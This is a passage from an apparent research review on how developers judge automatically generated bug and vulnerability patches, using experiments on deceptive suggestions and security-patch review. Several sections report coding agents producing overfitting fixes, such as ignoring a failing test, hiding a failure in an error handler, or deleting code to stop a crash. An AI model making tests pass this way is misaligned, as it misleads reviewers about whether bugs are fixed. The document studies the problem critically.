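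The paper also concludes that repair tools help people fix more bugs. This is true if we count different bugs, because two of the eight were fixed only by people whose report contained a correct patch. But the total number of correct fixes did not rise. Of the 32 tasks per group, the unaided group completed 17 correctly, the group given suspicious lines 16, and the groups given reports from SimFix and PraPR 15 each.

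PraPR returns every passing patch it finds, about five per bug in this experiment, while the other two tools return only one. Participants recognised a correct patch every time with the single-patch tools but only 60% of the time with PraPR, apparently in three cases out of five. PraPR also edits compiled code, so participants had to translate its patches back into readable Java, and this may explain the lower rate better than the number of patches does. Even so, 59% of those who answered a survey afterwards wanted tools to show all plausible patches instead of just the best one.

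### Candidates that look more alike

The repair tools in these three studies predate coding agents, and their wrong patches often differ from one another in obvious ways. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me Why It's Correct*, repeated the comparison with patches from CURE, a neural-network repair tool. Twenty students and eight professional developers each worked on three bugs, using a plain list for one, InPaFer for another and a new tool, iFix, for the third. iFix groups similar patches and shows side by side the values of the program's variables under each one. The candidates always included a correct patch, and participants had 20 minutes per bug.

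Of the 28 participants, 20 succeeded with the plain list, 26 with InPaFer and all 28 with iFix. The average times were 11.75, 11.13 and 7.51 minutes respectively, so InPaFer no longer saved a significant amount of time (p = 0.88). Wang and colleagues explain that many of CURE's patches differ only slightly, and that an average of 8.5 candidates remained after people had answered all of InPaFer's questions.

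One of the bugs was an integer overflow in a statistical test, where a calculation exceeded the largest number the variable could hold. The project's test used two samples of 1,500 numbers and only required the result to be above 0.1. CURE found 33 patches that passed. The correct one changed the type of the variable holding the product of the two sample sizes, `n1*n2`. Another replaced the product with `n1*2*2`, which doesn't depend on the size of the second sample but is small enough to avoid the overflow.

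With the plain list, 13 people worked through the patches in the tool's order, and 15 picked one by intuition and compared others with it. Many kept checking for several minutes after noticing the right patch. Only 7 of the 28 said they were confident in their choice, compared with 21 when they used iFix. Comparing patches this way is slow, but it is better than stopping at the first one that passes.

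Students with more than five years of programming experience were about 36% faster than less experienced students, whether they used the plain list or iFix. The paper does not report whether they also chose the correct patch more often. No students worked without patches or with only wrong ones, so the experiment can show that iFix makes choosing easier, but not that a list is better than no list. The designers of InPaFer and iFix tested their own tools, so independent replications would be valuable.

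### Several patches from coding agents

No published experiment seems to have measured how often developers pick a correct patch when given several agent-written patches for the same bug. The closest is *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), in which 16 users of coding agents each watched three agents replay part of one of the user's past sessions. Twelve concluded that a smaller and cheaper model was enough for the job. But they were ranking the agents and did not have to judge whether each change was correct.

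The gap may exist partly because developers usually see only one patch, which software has already chosen from several candidates. *A Single Patch Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a program that combines evidence from several candidates without looking at test results. It solved 426 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, 30 more than the best single source of patches.

In *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026), Team Atlanta, based at Georgia Tech, ran ten combinations of agent and model on 63 crashes caused by security vulnerabilities and reviewed the resulting patches by hand. Even with the best combination, about 20% of the patches that passed the automatic checks were wrong. The team then had a language model choose among the passing patches for each crash. Its choices nearly always beat the best single agent. Three candidates worked best on average, and adding more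 did not reliably help.

Team Atlanta found 145 patches that passed the checks but were wrong, all of them for 34 of the 63 vulnerabilities. On average, more than four of the ten combinations produced such a patch for each of those 34. In a case based on the network tool Wireshark, many of the agents relied on a packet length that an attacker could set to any value. A reviewer comparing several of those patches might take their agreement as a sign that they were right.

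## The 2024 experiment with deceptive suggestions

*Automated Program Repair, What Is It Good For?* (Eladawy, Le Goues and Brun, 2024) reports the clearest controlled test of how a wrong patch affects the person who receives it. The researchers knew in advance which of their suggestions were correct, whereas Tao and colleagues had graded patches by how acceptable they looked. They gave each participant at most one suggestion per bug and call an overfitting patch used this way a deceptive suggestion. The `% 100` patch for the leap-year bug would be an example.

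### Participants, bugs and suggestions

The 40 participants were graduate students and senior undergraduates from two software engineering courses. They had a median of 6 years of programming experience but only 1.75 years with Java, the language of all the programs. None had used a repair tool before.

The suggestions came from three tools. TBar applies repair templates, SimFix looks for usable code in similar parts of the program, and Recoder is a neural network trained on past bug fixes. These tools had patched 119 of the 395 bugs in Defects4J, but only 15 had both a correct and a deceptive patch. Eladawy and colleagues chose nine bugs that they expected to take between one and 30 minutes to fix. The bugs were small, such as a missing null check, a missing `return` or a wrong comparison.

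Each participant worked on four of the nine bugs, chosen and ordered at random, with a different kind of help for each:

- no suggestion
- the fix written by the project's developers
- a correct patch from a repair tool
- a deceptive patch from a repair tool

Participants did not know where a suggestion came from or whether it was correct. The researchers told them that a suggestion might not help and that the bug might remain even if all the tests passed. Participants could run the project's tests and use the internet, except for pages that showed the known fixes. They had 30 minutes per bug, though some worked slightly longer and some used time left over from one task to return to an unfinished one.

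Participants quickly found the faulty method from the failing tests, so those without a suggestion had roughly the same information as the 2014 control group.

### Judging the submitted patches

Participants edited the program themselves and could submit any patch or none. The researchers first labelled a patch as correct if it was identical to a known correct fix, and as overfitting if it was identical to the deceptive suggestion. They then ran the project's own tests on the remaining patches and labelled any that failed a test as incorrect.

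The researchers ran the patches that passed against a second test suite, which had high coverage and was generated independently of the project's tests. They counted a patch as overfitting if it failed any of these tests. The suites for seven of the bugs came from an earlier study, and the researchers generated the other two in the same way. Six patches passed every test, so the researchers examined them by hand, looking for inputs on which the patches might behave differently from the developers' fix.

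This method is much less subjective than the 2014 acceptability rankings, but it still relies on the suggestions being labeled correctly, and labels can be wrong. Recoder's developers, for example, first reported several of its patches as correct and later found that they were deceptive.

The results add up to 169 tasks instead of 160 because the researchers counted nine twice. For the bug Math-33, the tool's correct patch was identical to the developers' fix, so those nine tasks appear under both headings.

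| Suggestion | Tasks | Correct | Overfitting | Incorrect | No patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 15 (37.5%) | 6 (15%) | 4 | 15 |
| Deceptive | 40 | 8 (20%) | 27 (67.5%) | 2 | 3 |
| Correct, from a tool | 45 | 44 (97.8%) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Correct, from developers | 44 | 39 (88.6%) | 4 (9.1%) | 0 | 1 |

With a deceptive suggestion, people submitted 21 more overfitting patches than they did without any suggestion. They also submitted 7 fewer correct patches and 2 fewer incorrect ones, and 12 fewer tasks ended without a patch. More than half of the increase therefore seems to come from tasks in which people would otherwise have submitted nothing. This is still harmful, because an overfitting patch gives somebody a reason to close a bug report that would otherwise have stayed open.

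Eight of the nine deceptive suggestions came from TBar, a template-based tool, so the experiment mostly tested how people respond to one tool's mistakes.

### What "14,000%" and "65%" mean

According to the paper's summary, a correct tool suggestion increased debugging success by 14,000% and a deceptive one decreased it by 65%. Both figures are changes in the odds of success, not in the success rate, which starts at 37.5% in the table and so can't even triple. They come from a logistic regression that, unlike the 2014 one, has a term for the individual participant.

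The coefficient for correct tool suggestions was 4.94, an odds ratio of e^4.94, or about 140. This means the odds of submitting a correct patch rose by a factor of about 140, though Eladawy and colleagues describe it as being 140 times more likely to submit one. In the raw counts, the odds of success were 15 to 25 without a suggestion (0.6) and 44 to 1 with a correct one (44), which gives an odds ratio of about 73. The probability of success rose from 37.5% to 97.8%, so people were about 2.6 times as likely to succeed.

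The regression gives a higher figure than the raw counts because it compares the odds for the same person and bug, which usually moves an odds ratio further from 1. Both figures are very unstable because only one of the 45 tasks failed. If a second had failed, the raw odds ratio would have been 36 instead of 73. The coefficient and its p-value imply a 95% confidence interval from about 10 to more than 1,800. Correct suggestions clearly helped a great deal, but "14,000%" is not a useful measure of how much.

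For deceptive suggestions, the coefficient was −1.04, an odds ratio of about 0.35, or a 65% decrease in the odds of a correct patch. The probability of a correct patch fell from 37.5% to 20%. This drop was not significant at the 5% level (p = 0.081, or 0.060 in a model that also includes the developers' fixes). The implied 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.11 to 1.14, so the data don't rule out that deceptive suggestions had no effect on the number of correct patches.

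The rise in overfitting patches, from 15% to 67.5%, is much more certain (p < 0.0001) than the drop in correct fixes. The experiment gives strong evidence that people adopt deceptive suggestions, and weaker evidence that these suggestions keep them from finding a correct fix they would otherwise have found. The 2014 experiment also found a drop that narrowly missed significance, and the two results together make a real drop more likely than either does alone.

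### Time

Tasks took an average of 24.9 minutes without a suggestion, 23.5 with a deceptive suggestion, 19.6 with a correct tool suggestion and 16.6 with the developers' fix. Both kinds of correct suggestion saved significant time compared with no suggestion, but deceptive suggestions did not (p = 0.98).

Eladawy and colleagues conclude that people debug faster with correct suggestions than with deceptive ones. The difference was significant for the developers' fixes (p = 0.001), but the gap of nearly four minutes between correct and deceptive tool suggestions was not (p = 0.10). They also write that their results support the earlier finding that low-quality suggestions slow debugging, but neither experiment found this. In both, people who received a bad suggestion finished slightly sooner on average than people who received none.

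The time limit makes a slowdown hard to detect. Fifteen of the 40 tasks without a suggestion ended with no patch, and the average time would have been higher if those participants had continued until they found one. As in 2014, timing also stopped when a participant submitted a wrong patch.

Participants spent an average of 23.5 minutes, so most of them probably did not just paste in the deceptive suggestion. They had time to study it, and two-thirds still submitted an overfitting patch.

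### How often suggestions need to be correct

A repair tool helps on balance only if enough of its suggestions are correct. The paper makes this point but does not calculate what share would be enough, though its raw counts allow a rough estimate.

Let *c* be the share of suggestions that are correct, and assume that every bug comes with one suggestion and that people respond as they did in the experiment. The share of tasks that end in a correct repair is then:

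0.978*c* + 0.20(1 − *c*)

Without suggestions, the share was 0.375. Suggestions therefore raise the number of correct repairs when more than about 22.5% of them are correct (*c* > 0.225). The threshold is low because correct suggestions add about 60 correct repairs per 100 tasks, while deceptive ones remove 17.5.

Nobody who received a correct tool suggestion submitted an overfitting patch, so the share of tasks that end in one is:

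0.675(1 − *c*)

Without suggestions, this share was 0.15. The two shares are equal when *c* is about 0.78. Below that, a project gets more overfitting patches with the tool than without it. When *c* is between 0.22 and 0.78, the tool increases both correct repairs and overfitting patches, mainly because fewer tasks end with no patch.

| Share of suggestions that are correct | Correct repairs per 100 tasks | Overfitting patches per 100 tasks | Share of passing patches that are wrong |
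|---|---|---|---|
| No suggestions | 37.5 | 15.0 | 29% |
| 22.5% | 37.5 | 52.3 | 58% |
| 50% | 58.9 | 33.8 | 36% |
| 60% | 66.7 | 27.0 | 29% |
| 77.8% | 80.5 | 15.0 | 16% |
| 90% | 90.0 | 6.8 | 7% |

The last column gives the share of overfitting patches among all submitted patches that pass the project's tests. By this measure, the break-even point is about 60%. The threshold that matters depends on the project. A team with a long list of minor bugs might accept some extra overfitting patches to get many more correct repairs, but this would be a bad choice for software where a hidden fault is dangerous.

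These thresholds are rough. The 15% baseline for overfitting patches comes from only six tasks, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 29%. This uncertainty alone could put the upper threshold anywhere between 57% and 89%. The upper threshold also depends on which correct suggestions we use in the calculation. Four people submitted overfitting patches even though they had been shown the developers' fix. If correct tool suggestions had the same effect as those fixes, the upper threshold would be about 90%.

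The calculation also assumes that people would treat a suggestion the same way no matter how often the tool had been right before. In the experiment, two of the three suggestions each participant saw were correct. People may check a tool's suggestions less carefully if it is right 95% of the time, and so accept more of its mistakes, but they may learn to ignore a tool that is usually wrong.

### Where repair tools fall on this scale

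Older search tools often fall below even the lower threshold. Wu and colleagues cite a collection of 1,988 passing patches from PraPR, of which only 83 (4%) were labelled correct. A developer given one of these patches at random would probably have been better off without it.

SapFix, a repair tool at Facebook, produces correct patches more often. Eladawy and colleagues cite a report in which developers judged 48% of its patches correct but still modified half of those by hand. If 48% of suggestions were correct, developers would produce far more correct repairs but also more than twice as many overfitting patches.

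A newer system at Google also falls between the thresholds. *Catching Developers in the Flow* (Ziftci, Greene and colleagues, 2026) describes FlowAgent, a coding agent that runs when a developer's change fails its tests before entering the shared code. The agent tries to repair the change or its tests and shows the result to the developer. Three experienced developers examined its suggestions for 195 randomly chosen failures and judged 131 (67%) correct. At the experiment's rates, this level of accuracy would give about 72 correct repairs and 22 overfitting patches per 100 tasks.

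The numbers at Google could be quite different, because the developers who receive these suggestions have just written the change themselves. Some of the wrong fixes are also easy to recognise. In one example, FlowAgent marked the failing test to be ignored, and in another it wrapped the failing check in an error handler that hid the failure.

FlowAgent posted fixes on 295,508 changes. Developers previewed a fix on 65,069 of these and applied one on 28,554, or 44% of those previewed. Ziftci and colleagues don't report how many of the applied fixes were correct. Rejection is also a poor guide to quality, because some suggestions arrived after the developer had found the problem, and some developers retyped a correct fix instead of pressing the button to apply it.

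Audits of SWE-bench and similar benchmarks estimate that between two-thirds and nine-tenths of passing agent patches are correct, a range that includes the upper threshold. Agents of this generation almost certainly increase the number of correct repairs, but it is uncertain whether they also reduce the number of overfitting patches.

The upper threshold also depends on how convincing the agent's wrong patches are. It would rise to 83% if 90% of people who received a deceptive agent patch submitted an overfitting one, instead of 67.5%.

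### Suspicion and understanding

After each task, participants rated the suggestion's quality from 0 to 10. Deceptive suggestions averaged 6.05, compared with 8.75 for correct tool suggestions and 8.17 for the developers' fixes. The difference between deceptive and correct suggestions was highly significant. Some participants also expressed suspicion in their comments. One wrote that the patch was "treating symptoms rather than disease", and another that it had made all the tests pass but might not have fixed the bug.

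Eladawy and colleagues' conclusion that developers showed a strong ability to identify deceptive suggestions seems too generous. The average rating of 6.05 is above the middle of the scale, and a person can rate a patch slightly lower without believing it is wrong. The paper also does not report whether the people who gave low ratings were the same ones who submitted overfitting patches. Despite any doubts they had, most participants submitted an overfitting patch.

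The experiment's setting may have made it easier to approve wrong patches. Nobody would use the patched programs, and a student with a few minutes left may prefer a doubtful patch to none. In a real project, a developer could ask a colleague or leave the bug report open with a comment.

Participants also had to explain the cause of each bug. Their answers did not show that they understood it in 30 of the 40 tasks with a deceptive suggestion (75%), compared with 27 of the 89 with a correct one (30%). Some of this gap is expected, because a correct patch shows what was wrong with the code. The paper gives no figure for people without a suggestion, so we can't tell whether deceptive suggestions made participants' understanding worse.

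In 23 of those 30 tasks, the participant submitted the deceptive suggestion anyway. These submissions make up most of the 27 overfitting patches. People who did not understand the bug used correct suggestions about as often, in 20 of 27 cases, so their results depended largely on which suggestion they received.

Participants liked the suggestions even though one in three of those they saw was deceptive. In the final survey, 90% said the patches had helped them fix or locate the bugs, and on average they rated their likelihood of using such a tool in future at 9.0 out of 10.

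### Experience

Eladawy and colleagues found no evidence that experience protected people from deceptive suggestions. Years of programming did not significantly change the effect of a suggestion on correctness or time, and more experienced participants did not give deceptive suggestions significantly lower ratings relative to correct ones. The researchers call this encouraging because it suggests that repair tools may be useful to novices and experienced developers alike. The result could also mean that experienced developers are as easy to mislead as novices.

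The sample was too small to settle whether experience reduces the rate of overfitting patches. Each of the 40 participants received only one deceptive suggestion. Suppose half of the participants were more experienced and half less. If the less experienced half had submitted 17 of the 27 overfitting patches and the other half 10, the difference would be only just significant (p = 0.04). A split of 16 to 11 would not be significant (p = 0.18), so experience could reduce the rate by 25 percentage points without producing a significant difference in a simple comparison.

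The measure of experience was also weak. One participant reported 41 years of programming, while the median was 6. Given the reported standard deviation of 6.49, this answer accounts for about two-thirds or more of the variance in experience, so it could strongly influence a model that treats years as a continuous number. The answer may be a mistake, since the recorded ages ranged from 21 to 34, although ages are missing for 13 people.

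All the participants were students, and none had written the programs they were repairing. Their six years of experience included school and university courses, so it isn't equivalent to six years of reviewing other people's changes. The experiment can't show how professional reviewers would respond, especially those who maintain the project.

The 2014 experiment did include professional engineers, and it also found no protective effect of experience. But both samples were small, so the two null results are only weak evidence that experience makes no difference.

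In a later experiment, *Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?*, Huang, Mustafin and colleagues (2025) gave some programmers access to GPT-4o mini while they debugged. Those with at least five years of programming experience sent it 4.9 prompts on average and used its output about once. Less experienced programmers sent 25 prompts and used its output ten times. Only ten people had access to the model, so these averages are uncertain, but experienced developers might see fewer wrong suggestions because they ask for fewer suggestions.

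### Experiments with language models

No published experiment appears to have repeated the 2024 design with patches written by coding agents. The closest studies let people work with a language model but don't control whether its suggestions are right.

*Why AI Agents Still Need You* is an observational study of 19 developers who used a coding agent on 33 open issues in projects they had contributed to. They resolved about half of the issues, and did better when they worked with the agent in small steps than when they handed it the whole issue. The study had no comparison group without an agent, so it can't show how the agent's mistakes affected the results.

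Huang and colleagues included a control group in their experiment, randomly assigning volunteers to work with or without GPT-4o mini on nine buggy programs in the language Eiffel. Ten people worked with the model and 15 without it. Instead of running tests, participants checked their fixes with a program prover, which tries to prove mathematically that the code satisfies a written specification. A prover given the full calendar rule would reject the `% 100` patch even if nobody thought of the year 2000.

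People without the model solved more tasks and submitted fewer wrong solutions. No one with the model solved the hardest task. The recordings show some participants trying one wrong suggestion after another as the prover rejected each one. The researchers report that people spent far too much time doing this. The comparison is weak because the groups were small and four of the 14 people assigned to use the model never turned up.

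Still, the strictness of the check may partly explain why experiments that rely on ordinary tests, unlike the 2024 experiment, find more errors but no clear loss of time. A strict check exposes a wrong suggestion, so the person loses time looking for another, while a weak check lets them submit the wrong one and stop.

*Helpful or Harmful?* (Biolo, Tezza and colleagues, 2026) describes plans for a larger experiment with hidden tests. Participants fix security vulnerabilities in Python programs, sometimes by hand and sometimes with a chatbot. They can run one set of tests as often as they like. A second set, which tries other ways of exploiting the vulnerability, runs only after they submit. The researchers call a patch a "fake fix" if it passes the visible functional tests but fails a security test, and they expect more fake fixes when people use the chatbot.

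In a pilot with eight doctoral students, the opposite happened. Participants submitted two fake fixes in 16 tasks by hand and none in 16 tasks with GPT-4o mini. They produced 7 fully secure patches by hand, taking 15.6 minutes on average, and 8 with the model, taking 13.8 minutes. The sample is too small for a difference of two fake fixes to mean much. Participants also said they trusted the model's answers with little checking because they did not understand the vulnerabilities well, so the lack of fake fixes may be due more to the model's answers than to their own judgement.

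Biolo and colleagues plan to recruit 60 freelance developers for the main study and to offer newer models as well. The study should show whether people submit more fake fixes with a chatbot than without one, but it will not directly measure how they respond to a wrong patch, because participants will write their own prompts and receive different answers.

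## Reviewers asked to adopt or reject security patches

Most participants in the experiments described so far had to produce a fix. Papotti, Paramitha and Massacci (2024), in *On the acceptance by code reviewers of candidate security patches*, asked people only to judge patches that repair tools had written, which is closer to ordinary code review. The patches were for real vulnerabilities and had all passed the available tests, but most were wrong or broke something else.

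### Participants, patches and task

The participants were master's students in computer science at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, who took part during a course taught by the researchers. Of the 80 students, 72 made valid submissions, although the results tables contain 73 answers for each vulnerability. More than half had used Java in university projects, but 58% had no experience finding vulnerabilities and 77% had no experience with security testing. They received an hour and a half of training on vulnerabilities and, a week later, an introduction to repair tools.

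Papotti and colleagues ran repair tools on 79 vulnerabilities from open-source Java projects and obtained passing patches for only 14. They chose seven of these, including three infinite loops and a flaw that let attackers reach files outside a permitted folder. Each came with four or five patches, 34 in all, which three experts had sorted into classes:

- *Correct* (7 patches): the patch closes the vulnerability and preserves the program's other behaviour.
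- *Partially correct* (10 patches): it closes the vulnerability but may break something else.
- *Wrong* (17 patches): it passes the tests but changes the program so drastically that the experts judged it clearly wrong.

Partially correct and wrong patches are both overfitting patches.

The students saw the original and the patched code side by side in an editor. They labelled every patch as correct, partially correct or wrong. They also had to adopt one patch per vulnerability, even though every patch for two of the vulnerabilities was wrong. Adopting a patch therefore shows only that a student preferred it to the others, so the labels are a better measure of approval.

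### What the students approved

| Actual class | Labelled correct | Labelled partially correct | Labelled wrong | Adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 113 of 511 (22%) | 114 (22%) | 284 (56%) | 149 (29%) |
| Partially correct | 49 of 730 (7%) | 134 (18%) | 547 (75%) | 81 (11%) |
| Wrong | 127 of 1,241 (10%) | 286 (23%) | 828 (67%) | 281 (23%) |

These figures come from adding up the paper's counts for individual patches. Some differ from its summaries, in which partially correct patches were adopted 101 times instead of 81 and students recognised 43% of wrong patches instead of 67%.

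Papotti and colleagues conclude that wrong patches are easier to recognise than correct ones, and that code review filters them out effectively. The table supports the first claim only weakly. Students labelled 67% of the wrong patches as wrong, but they also labelled 56% of the correct patches as wrong. Someone who called every patch wrong would recognise all the wrong ones without knowing anything about the code.

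If only the label "correct" counts as approval, the students approved about 10% of wrong patches and 9% of all overfitting patches. This is far below the 76% in the 2022 experiment with graduate students, but these students also approved only 22% of the correct patches. Overfitting patches made up 79% of all patches before review and 61% of those the students approved.

Of the 511 patches that students adopted, 281 (55%) were wrong. This figure exaggerates the problem, because for two vulnerabilities all the available patches were wrong. For the four vulnerabilities with at least one correct patch, students adopted a correct patch 51% of the time, a partially correct one 18% of the time and a wrong one 31% of the time. Picking at random would have given 36%, 34% and 30%. The students therefore did better than chance only by avoiding partially correct patches, and they adopted wrong ones about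 as often as random picking would have.

### Errors they caught and errors they missed

Students were suspicious of patches that removed code. For five vulnerabilities, they were shown a patch from jKali, a Java version of the tool that can only delete functionality, and they adopted it in only 7% of those choices. For a flaw in the monitoring tool JavaMelody, 45 of 73 students adopted the correct patch. One student dismissed two patches for that flaw because they just deleted the relevant part, and picked out the one that fixed the problem.

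The same suspicion misled the students about patches for an infinite loop in Apache Commons Compress, a library for compressed files. Three of the five patches were correct and worked by removing unnecessary code. One student objected that these patches "just remove parts of the code", while another saw that the code was useless. More than half of the students labelled each of the three wrong, and they adopted a correct patch no more often than chance. Participants in the MIT experiment had also avoided a correct patch that looked too drastic.

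Students most often missed errors in patches from SeqTrans, a tool that learns repair patterns from past fixes. For an infinite loop in the image library Apache Commons Imaging, they had four partially correct patches and a wrong one from SeqTrans. Of the 73 students, 45 adopted the wrong patch. Only 30 labelled it wrong, compared with 56 to 60 for each of the other four.

Across all seven vulnerabilities, students adopted the SeqTrans patch 36% of the time, even though six of the seven SeqTrans patches were wrong. Choosing at random would have given a rate of about 21%. The students did not yet know which tool had written each patch. Papotti and colleagues suspect that the SeqTrans patches contained familiar patterns. If so, students were partly judging whether a patch looked like a security fix, much as Monperrus thought the raters in the PAR survey had done. Students also tended to adopt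 patches near the top of the list, which may explain some of the differences between tools.

In a second phase, the researchers truthfully told one group that SeqTrans was a security tool, and falsely told the other group that a general-purpose tool was one. Students could then change their choices. More students adopted the patches labelled as coming from a security tool, whether or not the patches were correct. In the group given the true label, 36 switches were from one wrong patch to another, and 17 were from a correct patch to a wrong one. Papotti and colleagues attribute this to authority bias, a tendency to defer to apparent experts. No group reconsidered its choices without a label, so it is unclear how many students would have switched anyway.

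### Why a blocked exploit is weak evidence

Wrong vulnerability fixes are easy to accept because the usual evidence for a fix is that something bad has stopped happening. A vulnerability report typically comes with an exploit, an input that makes the program crash or do something forbidden. Developers of repair tools often count a patch as successful if the exploit no longer works and the project's existing tests still pass. The test for 1900 in the leap-year example checks for the right answer, but an exploit test may check only that the program doesn't crash. The program can pass such a test by refusing the input, skipping an operation or returning a wrong result.

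Suppose a chat program receives messages that each contain some text and a number, `length`, which is supposed to be the length of the text. Two functions use this number:

```
show(msg):  copy(screen, msg.text, msg.length)
save(msg):  copy(disk, msg.text, msg.length)
```

The sender chooses `length`, and the program never checks it. An attacker sends 5 characters with a length of 500, and `show` copies 495 characters of neighbouring memory, which might include somebody's password. In testing, a memory checker stops the program when this happens, so the exploit shows up as a crash. A repair tool then adds an early return at the start of `show`:

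`if (msg.length > 100) return;`

The crash disappears, and the project's tests still pass because they use only short messages. The cause is still there.

| Stated length | Characters received | Function | With the early return | With a correct fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5 | `show` | shows nothing | rejects the message |
| 50 | 5 | `show` | leaks memory | rejects the message |
| 500 | 5 | `save` | leaks memory | rejects the message |
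| 200 | 200 | `show` | shows nothing (wrong) | shows the message |

A correct fix compares the stated length with the number of characters received, before either function runs. A reviewer who looks only at `show` and the crash report may find the early return sensible, since it rejects an obviously excessive length. To see the problem, the reviewer has to ask where the stated length came from and what else uses it.

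Crash reports can also draw attention to the wrong place. They list the functions running when the program failed, but the mistake may have happened earlier. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a bug in mruby, an implementation of the Ruby language. Its compiler packed the arguments of certain calls incorrectly, and the component that ran the compiled code crashed when it read them. The developers had fixed the compiler, whereas a coding agent added a check at the point of the crash. The agent's check stopped the reported exploit, which assigned to part of a string, but a similar assignment to part of an array still caused an invalid memory read.

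People make the same kind of mistake. *P2Patch* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet et al., 2026) traces one in plexus-utils, a Java library that unpacks archives. Unpacking a malicious archive could write files outside the chosen folder. In 2016 the developers added a check that each file's path began with the folder's path. But if the folder is `/tmp/x/target`, the path `/tmp/x/target_EVIL/f` also passes the check, so an attacker could still write to a neighbouring folder. The developers fixed this more than nine years later by including the separator after the folder's name in the comparison.

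### Crash-preventing patches for the Linux kernel

Shehada, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Kernel Program Repair*, checked by hand how many patches that prevent a crash also fix the bug. They built RGym, which tests patches for the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. RGym runs the program that triggers the crash repeatedly for ten minutes on 26 virtual machines, and a patch passes if none of them crashes. About a third of the bugs did not crash the kernel every time, so a patch that does nothing can pass a short test by luck. An earlier system's reported success rate of 5.38% fell to 1.4% under this stricter test.

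The researchers examined 31 randomly chosen GPT-4o patches that had passed. They judged 10 plausibly correct, meaning that the patch prevented the crash in essentially the same way as the developers' fix. Another 7 were helpful, meaning that they changed the right functions but did not properly address the cause. The remaining 14 (45%) were wrong: they prevented the crash but had little or nothing in common with the developers' fix.

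With so few patches, the 95% confidence interval for the share that were wrong runs from about 29% to 62%. The standard also depends on similarity to the developers' fix, so it could count a valid but unusual fix as wrong. But the researchers could not confirm that even the best 10 patches were fully correct. CrashFixer, a more elaborate kernel-repair system, had similar results in an earlier evaluation by its own developers: 33% of its patches were plausibly correct, 15% were helpful and 52% were wrong.

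### Retests in 2026

Several groups have since retested vulnerability patches that had passed the usual checks. In *Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair*, Yu, Shi and colleagues (2026) used the tests that developers had added when they fixed 209 vulnerabilities. Three repair systems, each run with two language models from 2025, produced 2,952 patches that stopped the exploit and passed the older tests. Of these, 1,250 (42.3%) failed the added tests.

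In one case, PHP's `range` function crashed on the call `range(9.9, '0')`, which should return a list of ten numbers counting down from 9.9. A generated patch stopped the crash by raising an error that the argument must be a string. The patch passed the existing tests because none of them covered such a call. It failed when the researchers ran the developers' new test, which checks the returned list.

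As with the tests added to SWE-bench Verified, some of these tests may reject acceptable patches, for example by requiring a particular error message. They also let some wrong patches through. The researchers examined the 1,702 patches that passed and found that 172 merely bypassed a check.

*PatchBench* tested newer agents on 213 vulnerabilities in C and C++ programs. Shen, Li and colleagues generated many variations of each exploit, along with harmless inputs on which a patched program should behave exactly like a correctly repaired one. Averaged over 11 agents, 83.1% of attempts stopped the original crash, but only 45.3% passed all the checks. About 45% of the patches that would have passed a simple exploit test therefore failed at least one other check.

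The best agent, Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, stopped the original crash in 97.2% of tasks and all the variations in 81.7%, but passed every check in only 59.2%. Many of its patches therefore stopped the crash but broke ordinary behaviour. In 41 of the 81 cases where it passed the exploit test but failed the stricter checks, it had added an incomplete check near the crash, like the early return in `show`. Another agent, Buttercup, stopped a crash in the network tool nDPI by deleting the block of code that extracted certain information about encrypted connections.

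These results probably overstate the problem for vulnerabilities in general, because the researchers chose ones whose cause was away from where the program crashed. The checks seem fairly sound, since the researchers inspected 18 Codex patches that had failed only the comparison of outputs and found that none had fixed the vulnerability.

Expert review gives similar figures. *SoK* (2026) reviews the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition for systems that find and patch vulnerabilities, and describes tests of two simpler agents on the competition's 63 vulnerabilities. Experts examined the patches that had passed the automatic checks and rejected 20 of 53 from Claude Code (38%) and 26 of 57 from an agent called MultiRetrieval (46%). When a vulnerability caused an infinite loop, a common mistake was to cap the number of repetitions without fixing the loop itself. Both agents ran on 2025 software,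 and Team Atlanta's later figure of about 20% for its best combination suggests that newer agents do better.

Iranmanesh and colleagues had an AI agent attack each patch as soon as the patch blocked the original exploit. In 41 of 101 runs, the agent found another working exploit for the same vulnerability. Some of these exploits may be minor variations on the original, but a patch that a minor variation defeats is still inadequate. The researchers used a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, for both attack and repair. With three other models, the attack succeeded in 31% to 47% of runs, depending on the model.

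For comparison, *SoK* (2025), a review of research on vulnerability repair, cites an earlier finding that about 12% of security patches are defective: 7% do not fully fix the vulnerability and 5% introduce a new one. But such a count excludes undiscovered defects, and the gap in plexus-utils remained for nine years.

*Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) points out that even trying variations of the exploit may not distinguish a patch that repairs the cause from one that does not. Expert review usually can, but the reviewer has to do a lot of work to reconstruct how the vulnerability arose.

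### From wrong patches to wrong approvals

The retests measure how many passing patches are wrong, but not how many of the wrong ones a reviewer would accept. If 42% of the patches that reach review are wrong and reviewers behaved like the Amsterdam students, about 23% of the patches they approved would be wrong, but they would also reject more than three-quarters of the correct ones. If they behaved like the participants in the 2022 experiment, about 38% of the approved patches would still be wrong.

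*P2Patch* provides limited evidence on both quantities from the same set of patches. Two people, who did not know which model or method had produced each patch, reviewed every patch that had survived the AI attacks and the regression tests. In the main experiment, they approved 98 of 99 patches. Iranmanesh and colleagues then tried attacks they had held back, all of which the projects' official fixes block. Only 76 patches blocked all of these attacks, so up to 22 of the approved patches (22%) were incomplete. Since the reviewers had rejected only one patch, they must have accepted nearly all the incomplete patches they saw.

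These cases were difficult because an AI attacker had already failed to break the patches or had forced the repair agent to strengthen them. The reviewers' checklist covered unintended changes, weakened security checks and new risks, but did not include searching for remaining ways to exploit the original vulnerability. The reviewers rejected 26 of 92 patches from another model, GPT-5.6-luna, so a reviewer can apparently be strict about what a patch changes and still overlook an attack that it leaves open.

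## How reliably people and tools label patches as correct

To measure how often reviewers approve wrong patches, researchers must first decide which patches are wrong. They usually do this by comparing each patch with the reference fix, which the project's own developers wrote and which ordinary reviewers don't have.

Some patches are hard to judge even with a reference fix. In *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs* (2015), an early trial on Defects4J, three repair tools produced 84 patches. The researchers judged 11 correct and 61 incorrect, and left 12 undecided because they did not know the programs well enough. According to a later report of the study, *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs in Java* (2018), one author labelled each patch and then discussed it with a second. No one else labelled the patches independently, so we can't tell from this study how often two people would have agreed.

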